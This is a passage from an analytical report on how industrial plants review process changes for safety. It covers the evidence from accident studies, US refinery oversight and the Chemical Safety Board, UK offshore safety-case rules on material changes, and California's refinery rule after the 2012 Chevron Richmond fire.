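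Accident reports alone cannot show whether the main problem is poorly conducted reviews or letting firms approve their own changes, because a review that stops a dangerous change usually leaves no accident to investigate. Researchers could test this better by taking a random sample of past proposals from many plants, including some that reviewers refused, and asking independent engineers to look for hazards in them without knowing what happened next. If the problem is mainly poorly conducted reviews, most of the hazards that firms missed should be in reviews that were late, incomplete or done by one person working alone, and reviews that followed the procedure should have missed few.

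The researchers would also need to know how much each refusal would have cost. If the same reviewers, following the same procedure, missed more hazards when a refusal would have kept a unit shut, that would be evidence against leaving the decision to people who answer for production. The researchers would have to compare changes of similar difficulty, since expensive changes also tend to be complicated. Williams could run a small version of this test by giving its new review group old green folders, with the names and outcomes removed, and counting the hazards the group finds that the original reviewers missed.

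## How strong is the evidence that internal change review prevents accidents?

Internal change review probably prevents some accidents, but the published figures do not show how many. The best evidence comes from individual cases such as Clairton, where a competent reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting the danger. Statistics are weaker evidence because they include accidents but rarely the dangerous changes that a review stopped.

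### What studies of past accidents count

In *Process Safety Incidents* (2016), Paul Baybutt, a process safety consultant, looked for common features in 80 accidents, 68 from completed CSB investigations and 12 from an AIChE collection of well-known cases. The federal process safety rule covered only 28 of the 68. In the other 40, the lack of a change review might suggest that MOC would have helped, but it can't show that legally required MOC failed.

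Primatech, Baybutt's consultancy, summarises a related analysis of CSB investigations, which recorded how often each kind of problem appeared. The frequencies ranged from 13% to 64% of accidents. Problems with process changes were in a middle group, along with maintenance and emergency preparedness. The average accident involved five kinds of problem, and one involved 13, so the share of accidents with poor MOC is not the share that better MOC would have prevented.

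A 2010 explosion at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, shows why it is difficult to attribute accidents to poor change review. (Six people died at a different Anacortes refinery in 1998.) Hydrogen had seeped into the hot steel of a heat exchanger and cracked it from within, a process called high temperature hydrogen attack. The exchanger burst and killed seven workers. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger (Seven Fatalities)* (2014), the refinery's previous owner, Shell Oil, had studied modifications in 1995 that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers, but did not consider hydrogen attack. A researcher could fairly classify the accident as a failure of change review, but it would also count as a failure of hazard analysis, inspection and industry standards.

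A better review in 1995 might not have prevented the explosion. Engineers predicted hydrogen attack using American Petroleum Institute curves, which showed the temperatures and hydrogen pressures each type of steel was supposed to withstand. The Board's computer model put the part that burst on the safe side of the curve, so a careful reviewer could have checked the curve and approved the change. The model also suggested that a hotter part of the exchanger had sometimes crossed the curve. If Tesoro had measured the real operating conditions, its own procedures would have required an inspection, although inspectors often miss this kind of damage.

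In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 incidents across several industries to find what contributed to them. Larger and newer samples can show which failings recur, but they still leave out the plants where nothing went wrong.

Clarke, an insurer's engineer, draws on nearly 25 years of visits to operating sites in *Common Failures in Management of Change*. He doubts that he sees any part of process safety management abused more often, with the possible exception of work permits. This is an impression rather than a count, but if poor MOC is also common at plants that run without a disaster, finding it after a disaster is weaker evidence that it was the cause.

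### The changes nobody counts

In an example with invented numbers, two industries each review 10,000 changes a year. In both, one in ten of the dangerous changes that get through review causes an accident.

| Invented figures for one year | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous changes proposed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous changes stopped by review | 950 | 50 |
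| Dangerous changes that got through | 50 | 50 |
| Accidents caused by those changes | 5 | 5 |
| Accidents from other causes | 15 | 15 |
| Share of accidents with a failed review | 25% | 25% |

In each industry, investigators would see 20 accidents, five of which followed a failed review. But review prevented 95 accidents in industry A, where it stopped 95% of the dangerous changes, and only five in industry B, where it stopped half.

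The share of accidents with a failed review can also change when the quality of review does not. If better maintenance in industry A cut the accidents from other causes from 15 to five, that share would double to 50%, even though reviewers were doing as well as before and the total number of accidents had halved.

To measure how effective review is, researchers would need the figures in the first three rows of the table. A firm can use its MOC files to count the changes it reviews. The number that reviewers refused or amended would give a rough idea of how many dangerous changes they stopped, although some of the changes they refused or amended would have done no harm. The number of dangerous changes proposed is the hardest to find, because it includes the ones that nobody recognised as dangerous.

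Researchers could avoid some of this by comparing plants that had accidents with similar plants that did not. Inspectors would assess MOC at each plant without knowing which group it belonged to. If they found poor MOC much more often at the plants that had accidents, that would be good evidence that MOC matters. It would not prove that MOC made the difference, because a company that neglects its change reviews may also neglect its maintenance.

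The choice of accidents to investigate adds another distortion. The Chemical Safety Board tracked 125 significant incidents at US oil refineries in 2012 alone, but Baybutt's 68 completed investigations covered every industry the Board deals with, and the Board had been operating since 1998. Accidents that get a full investigation are unlikely to be typical, and a long investigation gives investigators more time to uncover faults in management.

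### Have accident rates fallen?

Comparing accident rates before and after the federal rule took effect in 1992 would include years without accidents, but it could not show how much of any improvement came from MOC. The rule introduced MOC alongside training, maintenance, hazard analysis and other duties, and EPA added its own programme in 1996. Over the same decades, plants closed, installed better controls and changed what they made.

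Large accidents are also too rare for this kind of comparison to work well. Suppose that an industry averaged four a year and that a rule cut the average by 20%, to 3.2. If accidents happen independently, the count in a typical year varies by about the square root of the average, or roughly two, so chance would easily hide the improvement. For the difference of 0.8 to be twice its standard error, a common test, researchers would need *n* years of data on each side of the rule, where:

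0.8 = 2 × √((4 + 3.2) ÷ *n*), so *n* = 45

Researchers would need 45 years of accident data from before the rule and 45 from after it, and almost everything else about the industry would change in that time. Smaller leaks are more frequent, so studying them would give an answer sooner, but firms may report more of them once a new rule requires them to look.

Baybutt did examine trends over time, and Primatech reports that virtually all of the problems he identified were continuing, despite 20 years of regulation. This is discouraging, but the finding only covers problems found in accidents. The number of accidents could have fallen even if their causes stayed the same.

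Comparing countries introduces other problems. If a researcher compared US refineries with plants under a safety case regime, the plants would differ in age and type, and the two countries might not count the same leaks. The safety case regulator may also have inspectors with more expertise. If the plants it oversees had fewer accidents, the reason could be its power to reject a change, its inspectors' expertise, or the extra thought that firms give to a document they know an expert will read.

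### Who checks the firm's own reviews?

The federal rule requires an employer to certify at least every three years that it has evaluated its compliance, including its management of change. The employer chooses the auditors and may use its own staff, but at least one auditor must know the process. The employer must document its response to each finding and keep its last two audit reports.

Audits are well suited to catching some of the failures in earlier cases. At Geismar, anyone who compared the dates of the MOC form and the valve installation could have seen that the review came too late. An auditor is less likely to notice that a review completed on time reached the wrong conclusion, because checking the conclusion would mean redoing the engineering. EPA has adopted a requirement for outside auditors after an accident, but may drop it before it takes effect.

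Government inspectors visit much less often. OSHA stepped up its refinery inspections in 2007, after Texas City. *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* (Johnson, 2010) reports that OSHA inspected 14 refineries in the programme's first year and issued 348 citations, or about 25 per refinery. At that pace, it would have taken almost 11 years to visit the country's roughly 150 refineries. The programme did not cover all of them, because OSHA had jurisdiction in only 29 states and exempted refineries in its voluntary safety scheme. It began a similar programme for chemical plants in 2009.

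The refinery citations particularly concerned finding and correcting faults in equipment. Johnson gives no separate figure for MOC, but its rank among the citations would be a poor measure of how well it works, because inspectors can cite a missing form much more easily than a bad judgement on a completed one. A rise in MOC citations could mean that firms had become more careless or that OSHA had trained its inspectors to look harder.

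In March 2009, inspectors from Washington State, which runs its own inspections, audited the unit at Tesoro's refinery that exploded a year later. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the heat exchanger that burst was a fundamental part of the audit, but the inspectors found nothing about it that they could cite. This was the only audit under the federal refinery programme to focus on a unit that later had a catastrophic accident investigated by the Board. One case cannot show how often inspections work, but this one shows that an inspector can examine the right equipment well before an accident and still have no legal ground to object.

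The state had four process safety specialists, only one with a technical background, to inspect and regulate nearly 270 sites, or about 67 sites each. If each specialist did one thorough inspection a month (an assumed pace), a site would see an inspector about every five and a half years. A bad change could easily stay in place for several years before the state had a chance to review it.

Penalties vary widely. Johnson reports that in 2009, four years after fining BP for the Texas City explosion, OSHA sought another $87 million from the company for allegedly failing to correct the hazards. BP was still contesting this in 2010. The penalties at Geismar came to $36,000. Washington State cited Tesoro for 17 serious violations in 2009 but dropped 14 of them in a settlement. Kim Nibarger of the United Steelworkers union complained that the same problems were cited repeatedly and then disappeared,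 because the government lacked the time and money for long court fights. For a firm deciding whether to spend money on better reviews, the likely fine may matter less than the lost production from an explosion, which can cost far more, as it did at Torrance.

### The Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

The Chemical Safety Board's reports contain much of what the public knows about how individual change reviews failed. The Board can examine causes that no regulation covers, but it cannot fine a company or approve a change. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) puts the Board's budget at around $14 million and its staff at fewer than 50. Companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of the Board's more than 1,000 recommendations. The Board has criticised EPA's plan to relax its accident prevention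 rules as "a significant step backwards".

In November 2026 the Board was still operating, but its funding was secure only until 11 December. President Trump had proposed eliminating its budget for the 2027 fiscal year, the sixth such request since 2017 according to Safety+Health (2026). The White House argued that the Board duplicated the work of EPA and OSHA. A House subcommittee voted to cut the budget to about $8.2 million. Then, on 26 May, a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the full House committee approved $14 million the following week. That amount still needed approval from both chambers and the president.

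Congress did not finish its spending bills before the fiscal year began on 1 October, so it passed a temporary law that keeps most federal programmes at their 2026 funding level until 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists several exceptions, which do not include the Board. The 20 November issue of *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described talks on a longer deal as deadlocked and a government shutdown as increasingly possible.

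The Board was short of members as well as money. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the congresswoman for Longview, said at the end of May that three of its seats were vacant, according to Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that in November the Board repeated a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks from a safe distance. The Board, which relies on other agencies to turn its advice into law, had made recommendations on the subject to EPA and OSHA more than two years earlier, and both remained open.

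Closing the Board would also make the evidence on MOC worse. EPA and OSHA would still look for violations after an accident, but fewer people would ask why the reviewers had missed the danger.

### The dispute over activity-based rules

The Chemical Safety Board used the Tesoro accident to argue that the rules were part of the problem. It described US refinery regulation as primarily "activity-based", meaning that a firm must carry out certain activities, such as a hazard analysis, but does not have to reduce the risk to any particular level. The Board wanted a goal-based rule requiring refineries to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A firm would have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would be out of proportion to the risk it removed.

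Tesoro's conduct supports the complaint. In 2006 its hazard analysis team stopped reviewing the refinery's corrosion control programme after concluding that the review was "not a legal requirement". The Board admits that Tesoro had been doing the review badly, so continuing it might have achieved little. A goal-based rule would have required Tesoro to do a review that protected the equipment.

The same criticism applies to paragraph (l), which does not say how well an employer must address the five matters it lists. OSHA called the rule performance-oriented, but it mostly requires employers to complete activities.

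The duty to follow good engineering practice did little to fill this gap, because the API document that contained the hydrogen curves had few requirements a reviewer could use as a minimum standard. It used "should", which marks advice, 27 times and "shall", which marks a requirement, only once. It did not require firms to check their actual operating conditions.

The Board also thought that the system placed too much of the burden on regulators and gave them too little power. Inspectors had to prove that a firm had broken the rules, but firms did not have to submit their hazard analyses, and regulators could not reject a poor one. The Board wanted firms to have to show that they controlled their risks, and it wanted regulators to have enough money and expertise to judge whether firms had shown this.

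The industry had answered similar criticism four years earlier. Soon after the Tesoro explosion, Ron Chittim of API told Johnson that refineries had 1.1 recordable injuries for every 100 full-time workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing overall. He said the data showed an improving safety record. Charles Drevna, president of the National Petrochemical and Refiners Association, said refineries protected their workers better than almost any other manufacturing industry.

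These figures mostly measure injuries such as falls and cut hands, which a refinery can prevent very effectively while its pipes corrode. Bill Hoyle, a former CSB investigations manager who advised the steelworkers' union, pointed out that Texas City had a very low injury rate before its explosion. Drevna's association had given Tesoro's Anacortes refinery its Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007. Injury rates are also not evidence about whether regulators should set activities or goals.

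A better defence of activity-based rules is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector with modest training can check whether a firm held a review, who signed it and when. Judging whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable takes an engineer who knows the process well enough to challenge the firm's experts. Washington had only one specialist with a technical background. Giving that office the power to reject a refinery's plans, without more staff, would have led to long delays or poorly checked approvals. The Board's two proposals therefore depend on each other, and a legislature that adopted the risk-reduction goal without paying for the experts might gain nothing.

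Requiring a regulator's approval probably would not have prevented the Tesoro explosion either. The company had hired outside corrosion experts who did not consider the exchanger vulnerable, and a regulator using the same design data and API curve would probably have agreed with them. The goal-based rule would have had a better chance of preventing the explosion, because API had already identified high-chromium steels that resist hydrogen attack much better than the exchanger's carbon steel. If the law had required Tesoro to use the more resistant steel wherever practicable, the exchanger could have survived even though the experts had misjudged the danger.

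## When must a UK offshore operator get the regulator's agreement to a change?

British offshore law already gives the regulator a power that the Chemical Safety Board wanted for US refineries. Nobody may operate an oil or gas platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, which sets out how the operator controls the major accident risks. The operator must get the regulator's acceptance again before it makes a material change, meaning one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator first accepted the safety case. The operator decides on all other changes itself, and it is also the first to judge whether a change is material.

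### From Piper Alpha to the 2015 regulations

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Light hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. His central recommendation, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publication *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006), was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. The burden of proof therefore lies with the operator, whereas in the United States it lies with an inspector.

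The first safety case regulations, in 1992, required firms to get HSE's acceptance for revisions that made a safety case materially different, and to resubmit the whole document every three years. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* kept the acceptance requirement but replaced resubmission with a thorough review by the firm at least every five years. Firms needed fresh acceptance only if the review led to a material change. This saved a lot of paperwork, but it also removed a safeguard. Under the 1992 rules, if a firm wrongly classed a change as not material, HSE would still have received it for assessment within about three years, in the resubmitted document.

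The current rules followed an offshore safety directive that the EU adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) took effect on 19 July of that year and extended the safety case to cover major environmental damage. They apply in the territorial sea and on the continental shelf. The 2005 regulations still cover estuaries and other internal waters, according to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015).

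The law calls the regulator the competent authority. For oil and gas, this is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State, whose role is carried out by OPRED, an environmental regulator. According to HSE, the partnership has been called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR) since the UK left the EU. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* states that the government extended the regime to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production on 6 April 2026. HSE alone is the competent authority for these industries.

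### How regulation 24 works

The legal duties fall on the operator of a production platform or the owner of another installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. Under regulation 24, this duty holder must revise its safety case whenever appropriate, and always for a material change to the installation.

An ordinary revision takes effect as soon as the duty holder makes it. Regulation 24 does not require the duty holder to notify the regulator or send it the new text. The duty holder only has to keep an up-to-date copy of the safety case on the installation and at an address in Great Britain, where an inspector can read it.

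A revision to the safety case that makes a material change takes effect only after the duty holder has notified the regulator and the regulator has accepted it. At least three months before it wants to make the revisions, the duty holder must send the regulator a version of the safety case with them clearly marked. The period is six weeks if the revisions concern a combined operation, in which two or more installations work together. The regulator can shorten the notice period. If the period ends without a decision, the old safety case still applies.

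Read literally, regulation 24 holds up the revision of the safety case, not the work on the platform. Regulation 28 connects the two by requiring the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements in its current safety case if they may affect people's health and safety or the environment. A material revision becomes part of the current safety case only once the regulator has accepted it, so an operator who ran new equipment under arrangements awaiting acceptance could be breaking the arrangements still in force. The practical result, according to *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), is that a firm cannot make a material change until the regulator has accepted an updated safety case.

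The law makes some allowance for emergencies. A duty holder prosecuted for departing from its safety case has a defence if it proves that following the case would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety, and that there was too little time to revise it. Avoiding financial loss is not a defence, whereas Mosaic's emergency procedure allows a shortened review to avoid severe economic impact.

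The regulator may also direct a duty holder to revise its safety case under regulation 25. It must explain why each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days for a response. If it does not accept the duty holder's response, it may suspend the safety case, and the installation must not operate until the regulator lifts the suspension. Regulation 26 lets the regulator prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against a major accident insufficient.

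A duty holder can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, a direction or a suspension. The decision stands during the appeal, so the duty holder cannot run the changed plant in the meantime. For oil and gas, the Secretary of State is also half of the competent authority, so the appeal does not look fully independent. Breaches of the 2015 regulations carry a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine or both.

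### What the regulator does with three months

OMAR's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives its staff a timetable for assessing a material change. The timetable sets targets in days, so it does not show how long decisions actually take.

| Day | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The duty holder submits the marked-up safety case |
| 2–15 | An assessment manager carries out an initial review and can return a submission that has little prospect of acceptance |
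| 16–40 | Specialists assess the topics assigned to them and raise any issues |
| 17–59 | The duty holder answers the issues |
| Up to 80 | The specialists assess the answers and finish their reports |
| 81–85 | The assessment manager recommends a decision |
| 86–90 | A separate decision maker accepts or refuses the change |

The person who decides on the change did not propose it and is not responsible for production. Some of the failures at Williams's Geismar plant would have been difficult under this system. Williams would have broken the law by installing its valves ten days before starting the review, and someone outside the company would have read the answers in that review.

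Assessment under this timetable may miss hazards in equipment that the firm has not altered. OMAR tells its specialists to stay within their assigned scope and says they need not reassess information it has already accepted. At Geismar, the danger lay in the reboilers, which nobody had modified. A specialist asked to assess only the new valves could have missed it, as the company's reviewers did. HSE's guidance does let assessors consider how a revision affects other parts of the safety case. How widely they look depends largely on the instructions the assessment manager writes in the first two weeks.

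A three-month notice period would be far too long for some repairs. Nypro's staff designed and installed the Flixborough bypass in less than four days. An offshore operator in the same position would have to stay shut down or persuade the regulator to shorten the period.

### What makes a change material

The regulations cover only a few cases explicitly. Moving a production installation to a new location or converting it to another use is a material change. No well operation is a material change. For everything else, duty holders rely on guidance, chiefly HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011), a one-page information sheet issued under the 2005 regulations. HSE repeated the sheet's main test in its guidance on the 2015 regulations.

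HSE defines a material change as one "likely to change the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". It adds that such changes merit a review of the risk controls, even if the controls turn out to need no adjustment. A duty holder must therefore submit a material change even if it can show that its existing safeguards are adequate, because the regulator should see the new assessment.

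In practice, HSE expects a revision to be material if it could affect major accident risks or their controls, directly or indirectly. Its examples of direct effects include:

- modifications or repairs to the structure or equipment
- a larger inventory of hydrocarbons, meaning more oil and gas on board
- new technology or more complex operations
- new operational risk controls.

The indirect examples are a new owner or operator that brings a different management system, a major change of contractor, and use of the installation or its components beyond their original design life. US federal law has nothing as explicit. Under OSHA's memorandum on organisational change, a plant could change hands without a review if its covered processes stayed the same.

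A test based on replacement parts would never flag life extension, because nothing on the platform changes on the day it passes its design life. But the engineers who designed the structure calculated fatigue and corrosion for a certain number of years, and the safety case may depend on those calculations. HSE (2025) reported that recent inspections of floating production and storage vessels had found excessive hull corrosion and operators who did not follow their own integrity programmes.

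Taken literally, HSE's list would cover almost every change. Platforms need repairs every week, and a valve repair could in principle affect a major accident risk. The later guidance, as OEUK quotes it, limits the test to physical and management changes "of sufficient significance". This limit is sensible, but it doesn't specify how significant a change must be.

### Three changes on one platform

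Suppose an operator plans three changes to a gas platform in the same year. The platform and its figures are invented.

First, it wants to install a larger vessel for separating gas from liquids. The safety case relies on a refuge where the crew can shelter from a fire for 120 minutes while they wait to leave. At present, the largest section of the plant that operators can isolate holds 40 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The new vessel would raise this to 100 tonnes. If a leak feeds a fire at a steady 10 kilograms a second, the fire would last:

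40,000 kg ÷ 10 kg/s = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

100,000 kg ÷ 10 kg/s = 10,000 seconds, or about 167 minutes

A real leak would slow down as the pressure fell, so these times are rough. But the regulator accepted the safety case partly because the refuge would outlast the fire, and with the new vessel it might not, so the change is clearly material. It would still be material if the operator also strengthened the refuge to last three hours, because the regulator would need to assess whether the stronger refuge was good enough.

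The operator also wants to drill a new well from the platform. Drilling can be as dangerous as any offshore work, but the regulations exempt all well operations from the material-change procedure and put them through a faster one. The well operator must notify the regulator at least 21 days in advance, or 10 days for certain work on an existing well that involves no drilling. The notification must include a statement of how the risks will be managed, made after considering the reports of an independent well examiner. The well operator must not start if the regulator objects, but here it can go ahead if the regulator does not reply. The exemption covers only the well operation, so if the new well needed a bigger compressor on the platform, the operator would have to classify the compressor separately.

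Finally, the operator wants to replace the contractor that maintains its fire pumps, gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves. Two-thirds of the technicians would move to the new company, which would bring its own supervisors and planning system. HSE lists a major change of contractor as an example of a likely material change. The operator could argue that this one is an ordinary revision, since the equipment, the maintenance standards and most of the people would stay the same, and AXA XL's guideline for insured plants would treat another qualified contractor as a replacement in kind. But regulation 16 requires every safety case to show that the firm manages its contractors satisfactorily.

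Whether a change of contractor needs the regulator's agreement depends on what the existing safety case says. If it describes the operator's own system for supervising whichever contractor it uses, and that system will continue, the operator can reasonably argue that an ordinary revision is enough. If it relies on the old contractor's supervisors or planning system, the change removes part of the basis for acceptance. The operator should then submit the change, even if it expects the new company to do better. An operator with a vague safety case would find it easier to conclude that nothing material had changed, much as a vague design specification lets almost any gasket pass as a replacement in kind.

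### The duty holder classifies first

Under HSE's guidance, the duty holder first decides whether a change is material. In the portal described in OMAR's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), the duty holder finds its installation and chooses either "Material Change", which starts an assessment, or "Revision of Safety Case", which is for changes it does not consider material.

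HSE issued its 2011 sheet because some duty holders were "continuing to have difficulty" with this decision, 18 years after the regime began. HSE did not give examples of their mistakes or say whether they tended to submit too little or too much. OEUK later said the decision "can be challenging" and published its own examples for production installations. OEUK gives each type of change a default answer on a five-point scale ("Yes", "Likely", "Possible", "Unlikely" or "No") and lists the factors that could change it. OEUK intends the scale to make discussions with the regulator easier.

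The well procedure has a similar difficulty. HSE's *Understanding offshore oil and gas wells notifications* reports that well operators are unsure which changes to planned work they can notify as a material change and which need a new notification.

Duty holders also have a financial incentive to decide that a change is not material. If a modification would let a platform produce another 2,000 barrels of oil a day, which sell for $70 each, waiting 90 days would delay $12.6 million in sales. A firm that plans ahead can avoid most of this delay by submitting the revision while it is still ordering and building the equipment. The incentive is strongest for an unplanned change, when a failure has already stopped production and a manager has to decide whether the repair is material.

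A firm that classifies a material change as ordinary takes a legal risk as well as a safety risk, because its revision to the safety case has no legal effect and it may be operating in breach of the current version. The firm also has to keep a record that an inspector could read later.

### How someone might catch a wrong answer

HSE encourages duty holders who are unsure how to classify a change to discuss it with their assigned inspector before they decide. If they do not, HSE may challenge the classification, call in the safety case for inspection at any time, or direct a revision. These are strong powers, but an inspector must first learn about the change, and one who visits to look at corrosion may have no reason to read last year's ordinary revisions.

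Each duty holder must also have an independent verifier, a competent person or company that examines the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent one. Verifiers test equipment, look at designs and check work in progress. They are not allowed to examine anything they have been responsible for. US federal law does not require this regular outside scrutiny. A verifier might well notice a badly supported pipe or a shutdown valve that no longer seals.

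But verification is a weak check on whether the duty holder has classified a change correctly. Regulation 10 requires the duty holder to refer material changes to the verifier, so someone must already have decided that the change is material. The verifier reports to the duty holder, which must tell the regulator the outcome only if the regulator asks. Verifiers also concentrate on equipment, so they are more likely to notice a new vessel than an indirect change, such as a new contractor or owner. Duty holders probably find indirect changes the hardest to classify.

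The five-year review should catch mistakes that the other checks missed. It is also the best opportunity to see the combined effect of many small changes. If ten ordinary revisions each raised a risk by 4%, the total increase would be 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). Together, the revisions could have altered the basis for acceptance even if none did so alone.

The duty holder carries out this review too, and sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing it. According to OMAR, the portal does not produce an outcome letter for a thorough review, and a duty holder that hears nothing from its inspector does not need to do anything more. A team that misjudged a change could therefore repeat the mistake in the review, and only the summary would be there to alert the regulator. The regulator can order an additional review at any time, but again it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

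### The missing figures

HSE's information sheet, OMAR's assessment timetable and the portal guidance give no figures for how many material changes duty holders submit, how long decisions take, or how many the regulator refuses. They also report no enforcement against a duty holder for misclassifying a change. HSE's *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026) covers enforcement across the offshore industry, but HSE's summary of it does not mention material changes.

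A refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway. OMAR can return a weak submission after the initial review, and a duty holder can withdraw one after talking to its inspector. Specialists can also raise issues that the duty holder must resolve before acceptance. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the regulator gets weak submissions corrected or withdrawn before a formal decision, or that it accepts nearly everything. It would be more useful to know how many submissions duty holders had to amend and what would have happened without the amendments.

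The portal gives every submission a reference containing "MCS" for a material change or "REV" for an ordinary revision, followed by a serial number. OMAR could use these references to help check whether duty holders are classifying changes correctly. It could compare the two counts for similar platforms and look more closely at any duty holder that had filed many ordinary revisions and no material changes. Inspectors could read those revisions first, though the counts would not prove a mistake, since some platforms change very little.

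Without such figures, the case for the offshore system rests on its design. It makes a late review unlawful for the most important changes, and it lets an outside regulator insist on a better answer. The published documents do not show how often changes miss the regulator's review because duty holders misclassify them.

### The duty onshore

For chemical plants on land, Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) require the operator to tell the regulator in advance about a modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards. The operator does not generally need the regulator's acceptance before making the change. At sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, the operator must also review its safety report, the onshore counterpart of a safety case, and send in any necessary revisions. The regulator assesses the report and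 can prohibit a seriously deficient operation.

The types of change are much the same as offshore. SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports* lists changes to throughput or operating conditions, extensions of design life, the removal of safety-critical plant, and changes to the location of occupied buildings or the number of people in them. The last would cover trailers like those at Texas City. The consultancy warns firms to allow time for the regulator's assessment, and recommends reviewing the safety report more often than the required once every five years. For the firm's own review, HSE advises written procedures that base the depth of any hazard and operability study on the hazard, the extent of the change and the worst accident that could result.

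An operator that wanted to more than double the gas held in its largest vessel would therefore need the regulator's acceptance on a platform, but at a terminal on the coast it would normally only have to give notice. Notice gives the regulator a chance to object before the change, which OSHA does not get, and delays the firm less than a three-month assessment would. But an onshore change can go ahead if the regulator is too busy to respond, and in both places the operator first has to recognise that the change is significant enough to report.

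## What did California require of refineries after the Chevron Richmond fire?

California wrote its rule after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco, on 6 August 2012. The rule sets out which analyses a refinery must carry out, who must take part, and when managers may reject the results. A California refinery does not need the regulator's acceptance before it makes an important change, as a British platform does, and does not have to give notice of the change, as a British chemical works does.

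### The pipe that Chevron kept in service

The fire started in a crude unit, which heats crude oil and separates it into lighter and heavier products in a column. An eight-inch pipe called the 4-sidecut carried gas oil, one of these products, out of the column. The pipe dated from 1976 and had thinned badly because sulphur compounds in the hot oil corroded the steel, a process called sulfidation. Silicon in steel slows this corrosion, but Safety+Health's *Chevron refinery fire* reports that the pipe contained little of it.

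On the day of the fire, workers found gas oil dripping from the pipe and tried to trace the leak while the unit kept running. Federal investigators thought Chevron should have shut the unit down as soon as anyone noticed the drip, according to ISHN's *CSB Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*. The pipe then ruptured, and some of the oil formed a large vapour cloud that engulfed 19 employees. All escaped, narrowly avoiding serious injury. The cloud caught fire, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*.

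State investigators found that Chevron had not followed its own inspectors' and scientists' recommendations to replace the pipe, or its own emergency shutdown procedures once the leak appeared (Insurance Journal, 2013). The same crude unit had also caught fire in 2007 after another piping component failed. The state proposed penalties of $963,200, the highest in the history of its workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA. Chevron earned $26.2 billion in 2012, according to ISHN's *CalOSHA cites Chevron nearly 1 million for Richmond refinery fire*, so the penalties equaled about 19 minutes of earnings.

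The pipe failed after years of wear, so it isn't clear that a better change review would have prevented the fire. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board charted a percentage increase in the sulphur content of the 4-sidecut, the oil the pipe carried. More sulphur can speed up corrosion, although the temperature and the type of steel matter too. A rise in sulphur is easy to overlook because nobody has to fit a new part, and each delivery of crude may differ only slightly from the last. If the crude also stays within the unit's design limits, operators have no clear point at which to ask for a review.

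The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* concluded that Chevron would have switched to a more resistant metal years earlier if it had followed its own recommendations. The agency thought a law requiring Chevron to adopt inherently safer systems during repairs could have had the same effect. Such systems permanently remove or reduce a hazard, so they depend less on alarms or on people following instructions.

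### How the rule changes an ordinary review

The new rule is section 5189.1 of the state's workplace safety regulations, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (California Department of Industrial Relations). It took effect on 1 October 2017 and, for petroleum refineries only, replaced an older state standard copied from the federal rule. The text is still in dispute. Gruenberg (2026) reports in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* that a state board rejected refiners' looser version, and CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) describes a bill to put existing protections into statute.

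California kept the five matters that a US employer must address before any change, with small additions. For example, the refinery must consider its maintenance procedures as well as its operating procedures. California's rules differ more from the federal ones in other respects.

| Subject | Federal rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary repairs | Covered as changes, but not mentioned by name | Expressly covered, including temporary pipe repairs |
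| Reviewers | No required qualifications | Qualified people, using methods that suit the hazard, complexity and type of change |
| Training | Before the affected process starts up | Before the refinery makes the change |
| Major changes | No separate category | Two extra analyses |
| Staffing changes | Review if they affect a covered process | A separate assessment for certain changes |
| Workers | Consulted on developing the MOC system | Take part in the reviews |
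| Regulator's approval | Not required | Not required |

California's training deadline also works for changes that staff make while the plant is running, when there may be no start-up.

A temporary repair includes any temporary fix for an active or potential leak. If workers wanted to put a clamp around a dripping pipe, they would need an MOC review first, even if they thought of the clamp as maintenance. But a review takes time, and people may already be standing near the leak. Another part of the rule deals with this danger. Before a refinery lets employees near a leak, it must do one of the following:

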